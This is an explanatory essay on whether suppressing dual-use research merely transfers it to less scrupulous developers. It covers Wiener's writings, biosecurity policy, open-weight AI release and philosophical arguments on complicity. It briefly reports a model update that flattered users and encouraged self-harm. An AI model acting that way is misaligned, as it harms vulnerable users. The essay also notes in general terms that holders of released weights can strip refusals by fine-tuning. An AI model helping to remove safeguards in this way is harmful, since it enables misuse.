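# Does suppressing dangerous research hand it to the least scrupulous? Wiener's argument and the debate over secrecy

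## What it means to suppress research

Suppressing research means deliberately stopping people from doing it or keeping its results from spreading. Scientists, journals, companies and governments all do this at times, usually because they fear that someone will use the results to cause harm. The standing objection rests on the transfer claim, which is that suppression moves a technology's development to less scrupulous people instead of stopping it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made the objection in 1948, when he wrote that suppression would only leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Nuclear physicists, cryptographers, biologists and AI developers have all argued over it.

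The debate is mostly about dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines it slightly more narrowly, as research conducted for peaceful purposes whose products others could intentionally misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. WHO wrote the framework for biology but says its principles apply to other sciences. Because much ordinary science fits this definition, WHO uses a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could easily turn to harm with little or no modification. Proposals to suppress research nearly always concern that narrower group.

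### What people hold back

A group with a dangerous project can decline to do the work. It can also do the work and keep the result to itself, or announce the result but withhold the method, samples or equipment that another group would need. Or it can publish the result and method but not release the product itself, such as a working program or a living organism. Suppliers can also restrict access, as when companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests.

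The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. He separated data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea is all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it, so a group that announces a success can help imitators even if it withholds the method. Bostrom added that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

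A published recipe does not give away everything, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that a written account does not convey. Secrecy also does not prevent independent rediscovery, in which a second group reaches a withheld result by its own work.

### Who decides, and whom the decision binds

Abstention is one person's or organisation's refusal to do or share a piece of work. The refusal binds nobody else, so if a chemist resigns from a weapons project, the employer can look for a replacement. How much the resignation changes depends on the chemist's replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work instead.

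In controlled publication, researchers finish the work and then release the results in part, late, or only to chosen recipients. Authors, funders and journal editors jointly decide what to release. Their decision rarely restricts more than the one manuscript, since a rejected author can try another journal and a rival group can publish what it likes. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many editors have voluntarily begun to assess manuscripts for dual-use risks, but practice varies across journals and no international standard exists for weighing the risks against the benefits.

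Software poses a special difficulty for this approach. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that how-to information has no "sweet spot" at which a recipient knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. His example is the chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Without that code, users could do nothing with the model, but those who found a substitute online could use it fully.

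As an alternative, Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use a model through a service that its developer controls but don't receive the model itself. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and opened to approved users. The developer can vet customers, refuse certain requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The developer therefore decides who can use the model and how, although Shevlane noted that governments could regulate these decisions or outsiders could take them over. The restrictions apply only to users of that service, so a competitor who trains a similar model doesn't have to impose them.

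Classification is secrecy that a state imposes and enforces by law. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines this power narrowly. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make the initial decision to classify information. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The order bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security. Classification binds people who hold the state's information, but the order by itself gives officials no power over a laboratory abroad or a private researcher who reaches the same result independently.

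A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a line of research, and a ban is usually a halt with no planned end. Researchers can agree on a halt among themselves, a funder can make it a condition of its money, or a legislature can write it into law. It covers only the work that whoever declares it can control. On 20 July, for example, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. The policy covers every researcher, institution and agency that handles federal life-science money, and an institution can lose that money for up to five years over a violation.

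The policy has several gaps. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight but does not require it, though it warns that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for funds later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by US entities, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. The policy also permits purely computational research unless it involves a foreign body on a government list, and it only "encourages" other countries to stop. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, had already noted in response to an earlier proposal for a pause that domestic controls cannot oblige other nations to follow suit.

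### Why model weights differ from a paper

A current AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until together they turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Developers often call such models "open source", but most publish the weights without the training code or data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A person who downloads the weights receives the product of that spending.

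Someone who wants to use what a scientific paper describes has to build it first, which takes materials, time and whatever tacit knowledge the paper leaves out. But someone who downloads an AI model's weights can run them at once on a suitable computer. In Shevlane's terms, the weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool.

The phrase "a suitable computer" is a meaningful qualification, though. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest open-weight models still require a lot of computing power and expertise. They conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A lone amateur with a laptop gains much less from such a release than a criminal group with a rented data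 centre.

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights have been published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI products in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran as a service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights and more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which hinders casual users, but other copies survive. Tse and colleagues note that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, whereas opening it is irreversible.

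Released weights are as hard to recall as a printed paper, but they also work immediately and are easy for users to change. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and ship it with filters, but anyone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and weaken the refusals by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples.

The relevant measure of a release's danger is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. If an equally capable model is already available for download, a second one may add little. Bengio and colleagues caution that many small increases in risk can still add up to a large one.

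### The transfer claim in four parts

As a slogan, the transfer claim is hard to test. It becomes testable as four statements about a particular project and a particular group that might stop:

1. Other people can do the work.
2. They will do it if the first group stops.
3. They are less careful than the first group.
4. The outcome is worse than it would have been if the first group had continued.

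Suppose a university laboratory has half finished a program that finds security flaws in the controllers of municipal water pumps. Water companies could use it to fix these flaws, and criminals could use it to break into the pumps. The director is thinking of dropping the project.

Suppose two other groups have the staff and the computers to build the same program, but both are busy, neither has a sponsor for it, and neither takes it up. The first statement is then true and the second false. If one of them does take up the project, but is a national testing institute that vets its users more strictly than the university would have, the third statement is false because the work has moved into safer hands. If the successor is instead a small company that sells to any customer who pays, the first three statements are true. The fourth is still false if the company's engineers need five years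 to do what the laboratory would have done in one, and the water companies have replaced the old controllers by then. The whole claim is true only if the old controllers are still in service when the company starts selling and the laboratory would have got them repaired in time.

The fourth statement can also fail because the first group's results may reach others if it continues. If the laboratory had finished the program and published it, the careless company might have had a copy within weeks. Whether delay is useful then depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Where it helps defenders more, a year's delay deprives the water companies of a year in which to make repairs. Where it helps attackers more, the same delay is a benefit, even if the people who finish the job are worse. The case for taking part depends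 on a break-even calculation of how much delay makes up for how much carelessness.

Each statement also needs its own kind of evidence. Independent rediscovery is good evidence for the first, because it shows that others were able to do the work. It does not show that they did it because someone else had stopped, since they may have been working on it all along. The second needs cases in which a group withdrew and someone can trace what happened to the work. The fourth is the hardest to support, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

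A chain of four statements can also be improbable as a whole even when each one is plausible. Someone who gives each statement an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 41% (0.8⁴), though these numbers are only illustrative. Suppression can still be a mistake even if the transfer claim is false, because a pump program that nobody finishes can't be used to repair pumps.

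The form of suppression also matters. Abstention leaves every other group free to do the research, so the second statement is a stronger objection to it than to any other form. Secrecy makes the first statement less likely to be true by denying outsiders something they need. A halt that binds every capable group would make the second statement false.

People have taken five positions on these points. The first is that careful developers should take part in dangerous work and stay ahead, so that less careful ones do not set its course. The second is that research should go ahead under controlled publication, with the hazardous details withheld or sent only to people who have a use for them. The third is that the state should carry out such research under classification, with legal penalties for disclosure. The fourth is open release, whose advocates reply that secrecy mostly hampers defenders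 and outside critics, and that full publication lets them find and fix the dangers. The fifth is that the transfer claim is an argument only against partial restraint, and that a halt should bind everyone able to do the work.

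## Wiener's argument and his own conduct

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. During the Second World War he and Julian Bigelow worked on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. A plane keeps moving while a shell is in the air, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be. They looked for the best statistical estimate of that position from the plane's path so far. Conditions in the field did not justify the special apparatus they had in mind, but the same mathematics could separate a message from background noise, and the government used it for other purposes. The mathematics became part of cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

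Between 1947 and 1950 Wiener wrote four times about whether scientists should hold back dangerous research. He refused to give a paper to a missile engineer, then wrote that suppression was impossible, then offered to help a trade union suppress the automatic factory if the union wished, and finally argued that secrecy does not protect a country for long. Whether these positions are consistent depends on what he thought a refusal could achieve.

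### The refusal

The engineer worked on guided missiles for an aircraft company, which *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies as Boeing. He asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that organised wartime weapons research. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947.

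In his letter *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Wiener accepted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. He thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made this custom unsafe, because supplying information could now have the gravest consequences. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He also believed that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, so a scientist who did not want to take part in bombing had to be careful about whom he told.

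Wiener did not want the government to make that choice for him. During the war, military agencies had restricted what scientists could tell one another, even on the same project. He warned that the same policy in peacetime would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that censoring his own ideas might sound arbitrary, "but I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate". He had in mind the atomic scientists, who in his account had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it.

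Wiener did not claim that his refusal would slow the missile's development. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and he told the engineer to apply there. Since the engineer could get it with enough effort, Wiener could protest only "pro forma", or for form's sake. He said he was glad that the paper was hard to find because this let him raise the moral issue. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also said that he was drawing other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves, and any practical effect of his refusal would come through them.

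### Why he thought suppression was not a choice

Ten months later Wiener finished the introduction to his book *Cybernetics*, which came out in 1948. Its pages on the scientist's moral position, since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), are mostly about factories, though the atomic bomb is always in the background. Wiener had realised that a fast computer could take its input from thermometers and photoelectric cells and use its output to drive motors, and so run an assembly line with no workers on it. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm by making it compete with machinery. He expected the new one to do the same to the brain, at least in its simpler decisions, and to leave the average person with nothing to sell that was worth buying.

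Wiener wrote that the new science could do great good and great harm, and that its founders could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He argued that they could not suppress it, because the technical developments "belong to the age" and irresponsible and venal engineers would take them over if the founders held them back.

Wiener recommended that scientists make sure a large public understood where the work was heading, and that they confine their own efforts to fields such as physiology and psychology, which lay furthest from war and exploitation. He had already tried to spread the warning himself by approaching the unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation, listened with sympathy but could take it no further. Both they and Wiener thought that union officials knew a great deal about wages and shop-floor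 disputes but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of labour.

Some people hoped that cybernetics would improve the understanding of man and society enough to outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. Wiener called this hope "very slight". He remarked in a parenthesis that power, by its nature, is always concentrated among the least scrupulous people.

Wiener gives no evidence in the passage that the ideas belonged to the age, but he gives some elsewhere in the introduction. He recalled that in 1940 he sent Vannevar Bush, who ran a computing programme, five recommendations for a new machine. It should work with digits, use electronic tubes, count in binary, run from start to finish without human intervention, and have a memory that it could quickly fill, read and erase. The project had too low a priority to go ahead. Within a few years Harvard, the Aberdeen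 Proving Ground and the University of Pennsylvania were building computers anyway, and each new machine came closer to what he had described. He also recalled that he, the statistician R. A. Fisher and Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories had thought of measuring the amount of information at about the same time, each starting from a different problem.

These recollections show that other people could do the work, but they include nobody who held back. Wiener hoped that his memorandum to Bush had helped to popularise the ideas, and if it did, the later machines were not wholly independent of it. He also gives no sign that Fisher or Shannon was less responsible than he was.

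### The offer to the car workers

In 1949 a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making servo-mechanisms, which are automatic control devices. He declined to advise the company, and on 13 August he explained why in a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) describes the advice he would have given, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from instruments, and let it turn the shafts that work the machinery. A factory could then adapt the same basic machine by giving it different instructions.

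Wiener had no doubt that this would lead to factories without employees. He guessed that unemployment would reach a critical point in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers quickly. He did not want to be responsible for that, but he did not think his refusal would prevent it, because others would eventually urge such an obvious method on industrialists. He thought that merely staying aloof would ensure that the ideas went to people much less friendly to organised labour.

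He therefore offered Reuther a choice. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that served workers, or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed completely. Wiener would loyally back either policy and wanted no personal return. He warned in the same paragraph that his own inaction would not stop others from acting, because the ideas were "very much in the air".

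If Reuther was not interested, Wiener expected to look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labour policy and give it the ideas. He admitted that he knew of no group both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep the results substantially in its own hands. Anyone who wants to place dangerous work with careful people has the same problem, because a careful owner who loses control of the work after a year has failed to keep it from others.

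According to Triclot, the letter led to a few years of correspondence, and the two men considered setting up a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but the plan failed.

### The case against secrecy

Wiener discussed official secrecy at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a book for general readers. In the 1954 revision, he began by rejecting the popular belief that a country can store scientific knowledge as it stores weapons, because knowledge loses value as everyone else learns more. He wrote that a library of secret reports will not protect a country for long, because "there is no Maginot Line of the brain". He thought a country was safer if its scientists kept learning, and that ensuring they had the knowledge they needed was both harder and more important than keeping it from an enemy.

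Wiener's example came from the war. An integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Because the three projects were in different places and had different levels of secrecy, they could not share the solution, and the scientists in effect had to discover it three times. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably a good deal more. He thought an enemy would have had to make very valuable use of the result to do as much damage as the delay did.

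This is one man's recollection of one equation, and teams in a single country's war effort were more likely than a foreign rival to converge on it. It is also evidence that secrecy can work for a while, since the rules kept a useful result from capable people for months, though Wiener's complaint was that these people were on his own side.

Wiener's most important point is that knowing a problem can be solved is itself a large part of a scientific secret. A codebreaker, he wrote, gains most from knowing that a message is not gibberish, which is why people who send coded messages sometimes mix in meaningless ones. Similarly, once a scientist knows that a problem has an answer, his whole attitude changes and he is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener therefore held that the only secret of the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that such a bomb could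 be built, and the country had given that away to everyone. He thought scientific ability and laboratories were so widespread that others anywhere in the world could now repeat the achievement within a few years.

A laboratory that doesn't know whether a certain reaction is possible may try a few approaches, fail, and have to decide whether to spend more money on what may be a dead end. If it has heard that a rival succeeded, it can treat each failure as a fault in the method and keep going. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and the true share must vary a great deal. It should be large where doubt is the main obstacle, and small where everyone expects success but the engineering is slow and expensive.

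This point makes Wiener's refusal of the missile engineer in 1947 look even weaker. The engineer already knew that the paper existed and roughly what it was about, so by Wiener's reckoning he was about halfway to its contents before he asked. But if most of a secret is the fact that an answer exists, secrecy could still work before the answer is announced. Some physicists tried this with nuclear fission. Wiener's argument is much stronger against hiding the details of a device that the world has already seen work.

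Wiener also argued that scientific secrets do not last because a rival can bypass a state's guarded documents and staff by studying the same laws of nature. He thought that people's integrity protects a secret less well than the difficulty of the original discovery did. He concluded that any scientific secret will spread in time, and that a decade is a long time in this competition. In the long run, he wrote, a country that arms itself also arms its enemies, so each new weapon forces it to look for another.

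Wiener did not closely examine whether a few years' delay might be worthwhile. His story of the three projects suggests he might have answered that rules delaying an attacker may also delay the people working on the defence.

### The argument step by step

Wiener never set out his case against suppression formally. It needs roughly these premises and conclusions:

1. The new technology can do great good and great harm.
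2. Its ideas are widespread enough that other people can develop it.
3. Industry and the military want it and will pay for it.
4. A scientist who holds back does not bind anyone else.
5. Therefore, if scrupulous scientists hold back, other people will develop it anyway.
6. The people who carry on are less scrupulous than those who hold back.
7. Therefore suppression leaves the technology to less scrupulous people.
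8. The technology does more harm in their hands than it would if the scrupulous scientists had continued.
9. Therefore suppression does more harm than good.

Wiener stated that the technology could do good and harm and that its ideas were already circulating. His complaint that Americans judged such machines by the money they saved implies that there would be buyers, and he told Reuther that doing nothing himself would not stop others. People who stop for moral reasons are also plausibly more scrupulous on average than those who don't. This need not hold in any given case, since some people carry on because they think they can make the work safer.

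The argument's weak point is the claim that the outcome is worse when less scrupulous people do the work. Wiener did not argue for this claim, and his own remarks count against it. If power always collects in the hands of the most unscrupulous, then a conscientious engineer who designs an automatic factory is designing it for them too, and the engineer's character makes little difference to what they do with it. Wiener had said something very similar about the atomic scientists and the people who received their bomb. The claim depends on developers keeping some control over the result, and Wiener doubted that they did.

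Wiener's advice to scientists fits this doubt better than it fits the transfer claim. He told them to go into physiology and psychology, which leaves automatic control to the engineers he had warned about. If careful engineers made automatic control safer, he should have told them to stay and work on it. He didn't conclude from his line about venal engineers that scientists should take part, though it can sound like an argument for doing so.

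The recommendation to inform the public makes more sense given these premises. Wiener thought the answer to automation was a society based on values other than buying and selling. A public that understood the danger might change what industry and the state were willing to pay for. That would weaken the premise about demand, which no individual refusal could do.

He also had reason to doubt that any field was remote enough to be safe. In 1940 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, whom Wiener regarded as a mentor, wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, notes that physicists were already doing experiments aimed at building an atomic bomb. Wiener called Hardy's attitude "pure escapism" and pointed out that electrical engineers used number theory. He had another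 example from his own work on systems for aiming guns, during which he and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether patients ever overshoot and swing back and forth when they reach for something, as a badly adjusted steering engine does. Rosenblueth recognised a known tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Since an idea from gunnery could help a physiologist, research in physiology might also have uses in gunnery.

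### Whether his conduct was consistent

In January 1947, Wiener refused to give the missile engineer a paper. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated that November, he mentioned a wartime report on his and Bigelow's predictors and wave filters. He wrote that the report had been secret, then restricted, and was now out of print but due to be reprinted. A reference list in the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) identifies it as Report 370 in the National Defense Research Committee's records, dated 1 February 1942. Technology Press and Wiley published it in 1949 as *Extrapolation, Interpolation and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*, adding "with Engineering Applications" to the title.

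This was probably the paper the engineer wanted. Wiener wrote both documents for the same committee, both were out of print in 1947, and a method for predicting the path of a moving target would interest someone designing a missile. But Wiener did not name the requested paper in his letter, and he may have written others for the committee.

If it was the same paper, the engineer could buy it about two years after Wiener refused to send it. Much of its content was already circulating. Wiener had lectured on part of his work at MIT in the summer of 1945, other mathematicians had written papers explaining it, and by his own account a large share of the statisticians and communication engineers in the United States and Britain knew the ideas by the end of the war. The reprint did not break his pledge, which was about future work, but it shows that he was not trying to keep the theory from weapons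 designers in general.

His conduct is easier to defend if he was distinguishing between helping a weapons project directly and publishing general theory. Prediction theory had many civilian uses, such as designing filters for communication equipment, but he saw no good use for guided missiles. The transfer claim is much weaker in such a case, because a responsible builder and an irresponsible one would both be making a device for killing civilians. A scientist can then refuse, fully expecting someone else to do the work, without making the result worse. Later writers on ethics have asked whether such a refusal can be a duty even when it doesn't change the outcome.

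Wiener's view of missiles was too sweeping, though. A guided missile can also shoot down a bomber, which is close to the task he had developed his theory for. If missiles have defensive uses, it matters again who builds them.

James Fenwick, a columnist for the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, questioned the line between harmful and harmless work within months of the letter. In *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener honest and courageous and agreed that the military had taken over most serious research. He was more critical in a second column a week later. He asked whether suppressing some scientific information committed Wiener to suppressing all new data, since nobody could tell what might later have a military use, and how anyone could oppose killing civilians with missiles but condone killing them by area bombing. He also thought Wiener was wrong to blame the military, because scientists,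 including Albert Einstein, had alerted it to the possibilities of nuclear fission.

The question about area bombing does not apply to Wiener, who had not defended it and had said that he did not want to take part in the bombing of defenceless peoples. The question about future uses is much better. Wiener's pledge covered anything that "may do damage". On a strict reading, this would rule out a large part of applied mathematics, as well as *Cybernetics*, which describes machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. On a looser reading, he was promising only to avoid weapons work. He could keep that promise and still publish general theory that might prove more useful to an army than any single paper.

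Still, Fenwick's objection leaves room for options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Nobody can foresee every use, but some are much easier to foresee than others. A request from a missile project is strong evidence that the recipient will use the material for missiles, whereas a textbook on filters has thousands of possible readers. A scientist can reasonably act on that difference without having an exact rule for what to withhold.

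Fenwick also argued that one person's refusal could do little because research had become collective and only big business or the government could pay for it. He noted that Harvard, MIT and Columbia together had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war. He called such refusals a "brave but utopian gesture" and thought that only socialism would remove the causes of war. Wiener had already conceded most of the argument about individual refusal when he called his protest pro forma, and later that year he made a version of it himself, that a single scientist cannot stop a field.

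Wiener's offer to help Reuther suppress automatic control is harder to reconcile with the rest. In 1948 he had said that scientists did not have the choice of suppressing it, yet in 1949 he offered that choice to a trade union. One difference is that the UAW, which Triclot describes as one of the most powerful unions in the United States, could have called strikes against automatic assembly lines. Strikes would have bound employers in a way that a scientist's silence could not. But the union had no hold over factories abroad, and Wiener had written that "the hucksters recognize no national boundary". *Cybernetics*, which described the automatic factory, had also been on sale since the previous year, so the ideas could no longer be completely suppressed.

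Wiener therefore seems to have offered to support a policy he expected to fail. Most likely, he thought the decision belonged to the people who stood to lose their jobs. He called the matter one of public policy, and he had earlier insisted on having a part in any censorship of his own work. This explains why he would go along with the union's choice, but it doesn't show that suppression could have worked.

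According to Triclot, Wiener first thought that he could destroy his work or keep it to himself, but later decided that it was better to publicize his results because others would soon reach them too, perhaps with less concern for the consequences. Triclot calls this position very difficult, if not contradictory, because Wiener held inventors responsible for their inventions while believing that invention had become collective. But a change of mind cannot be the whole explanation, because Wiener went on refusing after *Cybernetics* appeared. In 1949 he rejected the industrial company while telling Reuther that his refusal would not stop anyone.

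He kept to this for the rest of his career. The IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) reports that he refused projects with potential uses in weapons and avoided Department of Defense grants, which in many ways cut his career short. According to Heims, Einstein regarded Wiener's attitude to the military as exemplary, but most of his scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric at best. He remained a professor at MIT, which was heavily involved in the partnership between government and science that he criticised.

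Triclot adds that Wiener left computer science, where most of the money came from the military or related agencies, and worked on prostheses for disabled people. This was close to what he had recommended in 1948. His departure could not have halted work on computers, because by his own account, while he was still advising on the subject during the war, Harvard, Aberdeen, Pennsylvania, the Institute for Advanced Study at Princeton and MIT either had begun building them or soon would.

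## The case for taking part so that careful developers lead

Wiener expected less scrupulous people to take over any work that scrupulous ones dropped, but he still advised scientists to leave the dangerous fields. Others share his premise but argue that a careful person should do the work if someone worse would otherwise do it. Philosophers have examined this reasoning through the case of a single chemist, and the AI company Anthropic now uses a version of it to explain why it would not stop its work while others continued.

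### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the standard example in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife works to support the family, and the resulting strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously. He admits that he is helping George partly because this other chemist alarms him.

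Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's well-being. By that standard, Williams wrote, George should obviously take the job. His family would have an income, and the weapons research would go more slowly.

Williams considered whether less direct effects could reverse this answer. George might feel wretched in the job, but if taking it is the best thing to do, a utilitarian must regard his guilt as irrational and can give it little or no weight. George might also set a bad example, but Williams doubted it, since George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

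Williams's own objection was about responsibility and integrity. On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he called negative responsibility. He thought this gave other people's plans too much control over one's decisions. George may have built part of his life around opposing these weapons, yet the utilitarian asks him to set that commitment aside because a stranger's ambitions mean that taking the job would have better consequences. Williams considered this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, and he concluded that George would be wrong to take the job.

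Williams was less sure about a companion case. A traveller, Jim, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should accept. He suggested it might matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him, while the victims of George's research are hypothetical.

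Williams's concession about Jim limits when integrity can justify refusing to work on a dangerous technology. If saving nineteen lives can outweigh Jim's objection to killing, a large enough reduction in the risk of a catastrophe might outweigh George's objection to weapons research. Williams also accepted that George's refusal would hand the work to a rival who would do more harm, but argued that George may refuse anyway.

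### Glover on "It makes no difference"

Jonathan Glover took the consequentialist side, which judges acts by their outcomes. His paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" came out in 1975 and later in Polish, as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). One of his main examples is a scientist who joins a chemical and biological weapons programme and says, truthfully, that someone else would do the work if he did not. Glover pointed out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or someone who runs a gas chamber, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but he thought a consequentialist would find it very hard to refute.

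One familiar reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejected this reply because the answer depends on how fully one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the scientist's policy is to take such a job only when an equally qualified person otherwise would, and if everyone followed that policy, nothing would change. Leaving other people's reactions out of the description can be dangerous. A state that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed if no other state did.

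Glover thought the side effects of taking the weapons research job were a better reply. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, whereas rival applicants probably do not choose their work for its social value. Refusing on principle may slightly change what colleagues think respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considered someone who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting sacked. This requires constant deceit, which may spread to the rest of the person's life, and the accompanying self-disgust could weaken their ability to act morally at all.

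Small side effects can also build on one another, in what Glover called spirals. When people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls and more people abandon it. Similarly, a few refusals could make weapons work less respectable and the next refusal easier, until the laboratory has trouble filling its posts. That would undermine the assumption that a replacement is always available. Glover warned that nobody can reliably predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

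Glover also argued that a contribution too small to notice still counts when it adds to a harm that is a matter of degree. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take all the food, and Glover held each of them responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a laboratory can't excuse speeding up a dangerous field by saying that its effect is small.

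Glover conceded that side effects do not always make it right to refuse. A scientist with little influence, a large family to support and hardly any chance of finding another job may well be right to take the post, even though the work is bad. George's circumstances are similar, so on this view he should probably accept.

Glover was unconvinced by the appeal to integrity. He called the idea that one must not bring about the evil oneself "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after a line in the novelist's Nobel lecture, and objected that other people will probably suffer when someone follows it. He also doubted that overruling a moral feeling destroys a person's integrity. Someone who is revolted by experiments on animals, for example, may think about their importance for medicine and decide that the first reaction was too strong. Glover thought people resist this conclusion partly because they admire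 those who refuse, and so confuse judging someone's character with judging what that person should do.

Glover therefore accepted the excuse unless side effects defeat it, but added that this "sometimes should not be publicized". He was answering the worry that most people are too unsubtle, or too biased in their own favour, to apply such reasoning safely.

### When taking part lowers the risk

In both philosophers' examples someone else is certain to do the work. Usually nobody knows that, so the decision depends on probabilities. Let r be the probability that a careful developer causes a disaster, and s the higher probability that a careless one does. Let q be the chance that the careless developer goes ahead if the careful one abstains. The risk after abstention is q × s. If the careful developer takes part and this keeps the rival out, the risk is r. Abstaining is therefore safer when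 qs is less than r, which is the same as:

q < r/s

If r is 0.10 and s is 0.30, the careful developer should abstain only if q, the chance that the rival steps in, is below the break-even point of one third. If q is 0.8, abstaining leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, and taking part cuts it to 0.10.

That calculation assumes that the careful developer displaces the careless one. If the rival is just as likely to go ahead whether or not the careful developer takes part, either could cause a disaster. Assuming the two risks are independent, the chance that neither does is 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.684, so the total risk is about 0.32, compared with 0.24 if the careful developer stays out.

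Taking part also may not displace a rival. With these numbers, it lowers the total risk only if it has at least a 35% chance of keeping out a rival who would otherwise have gone ahead. George's case is unusually favourable because there is only one post, so if he takes it his rival cannot. A new AI laboratory does not fill such a vacancy. It may take customers, staff and computer chips from careless competitors, but it may also attract new investors to the field and show other companies that a product will sell.

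A careful developer who displaces nobody could reduce the risk by making rivals safer, perhaps by publishing a protective method that they adopt. In the example, the developer would have to lower s from 0.30 to below about 0.19 to offset the danger it adds. A developer might have that much influence, but this is a much stronger claim than saying it is more careful than its rivals.

The probabilities also need a time limit. As in the water-pump example, a rival may finish too late to do any harm, so q should include only the chance that it finishes in time. A long enough delay makes q small, even if nobody can prevent the work for ever. The formula also leaves out how bad each disaster would be and whatever good the technology would do.

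Finally, competition may raise r above 0.10, because a developer who is careful when working alone may cut corners to keep up with a rival. If r rises above 0.24, abstaining is safer even if taking part would certainly displace the rival.

### How a race changes the careful developer

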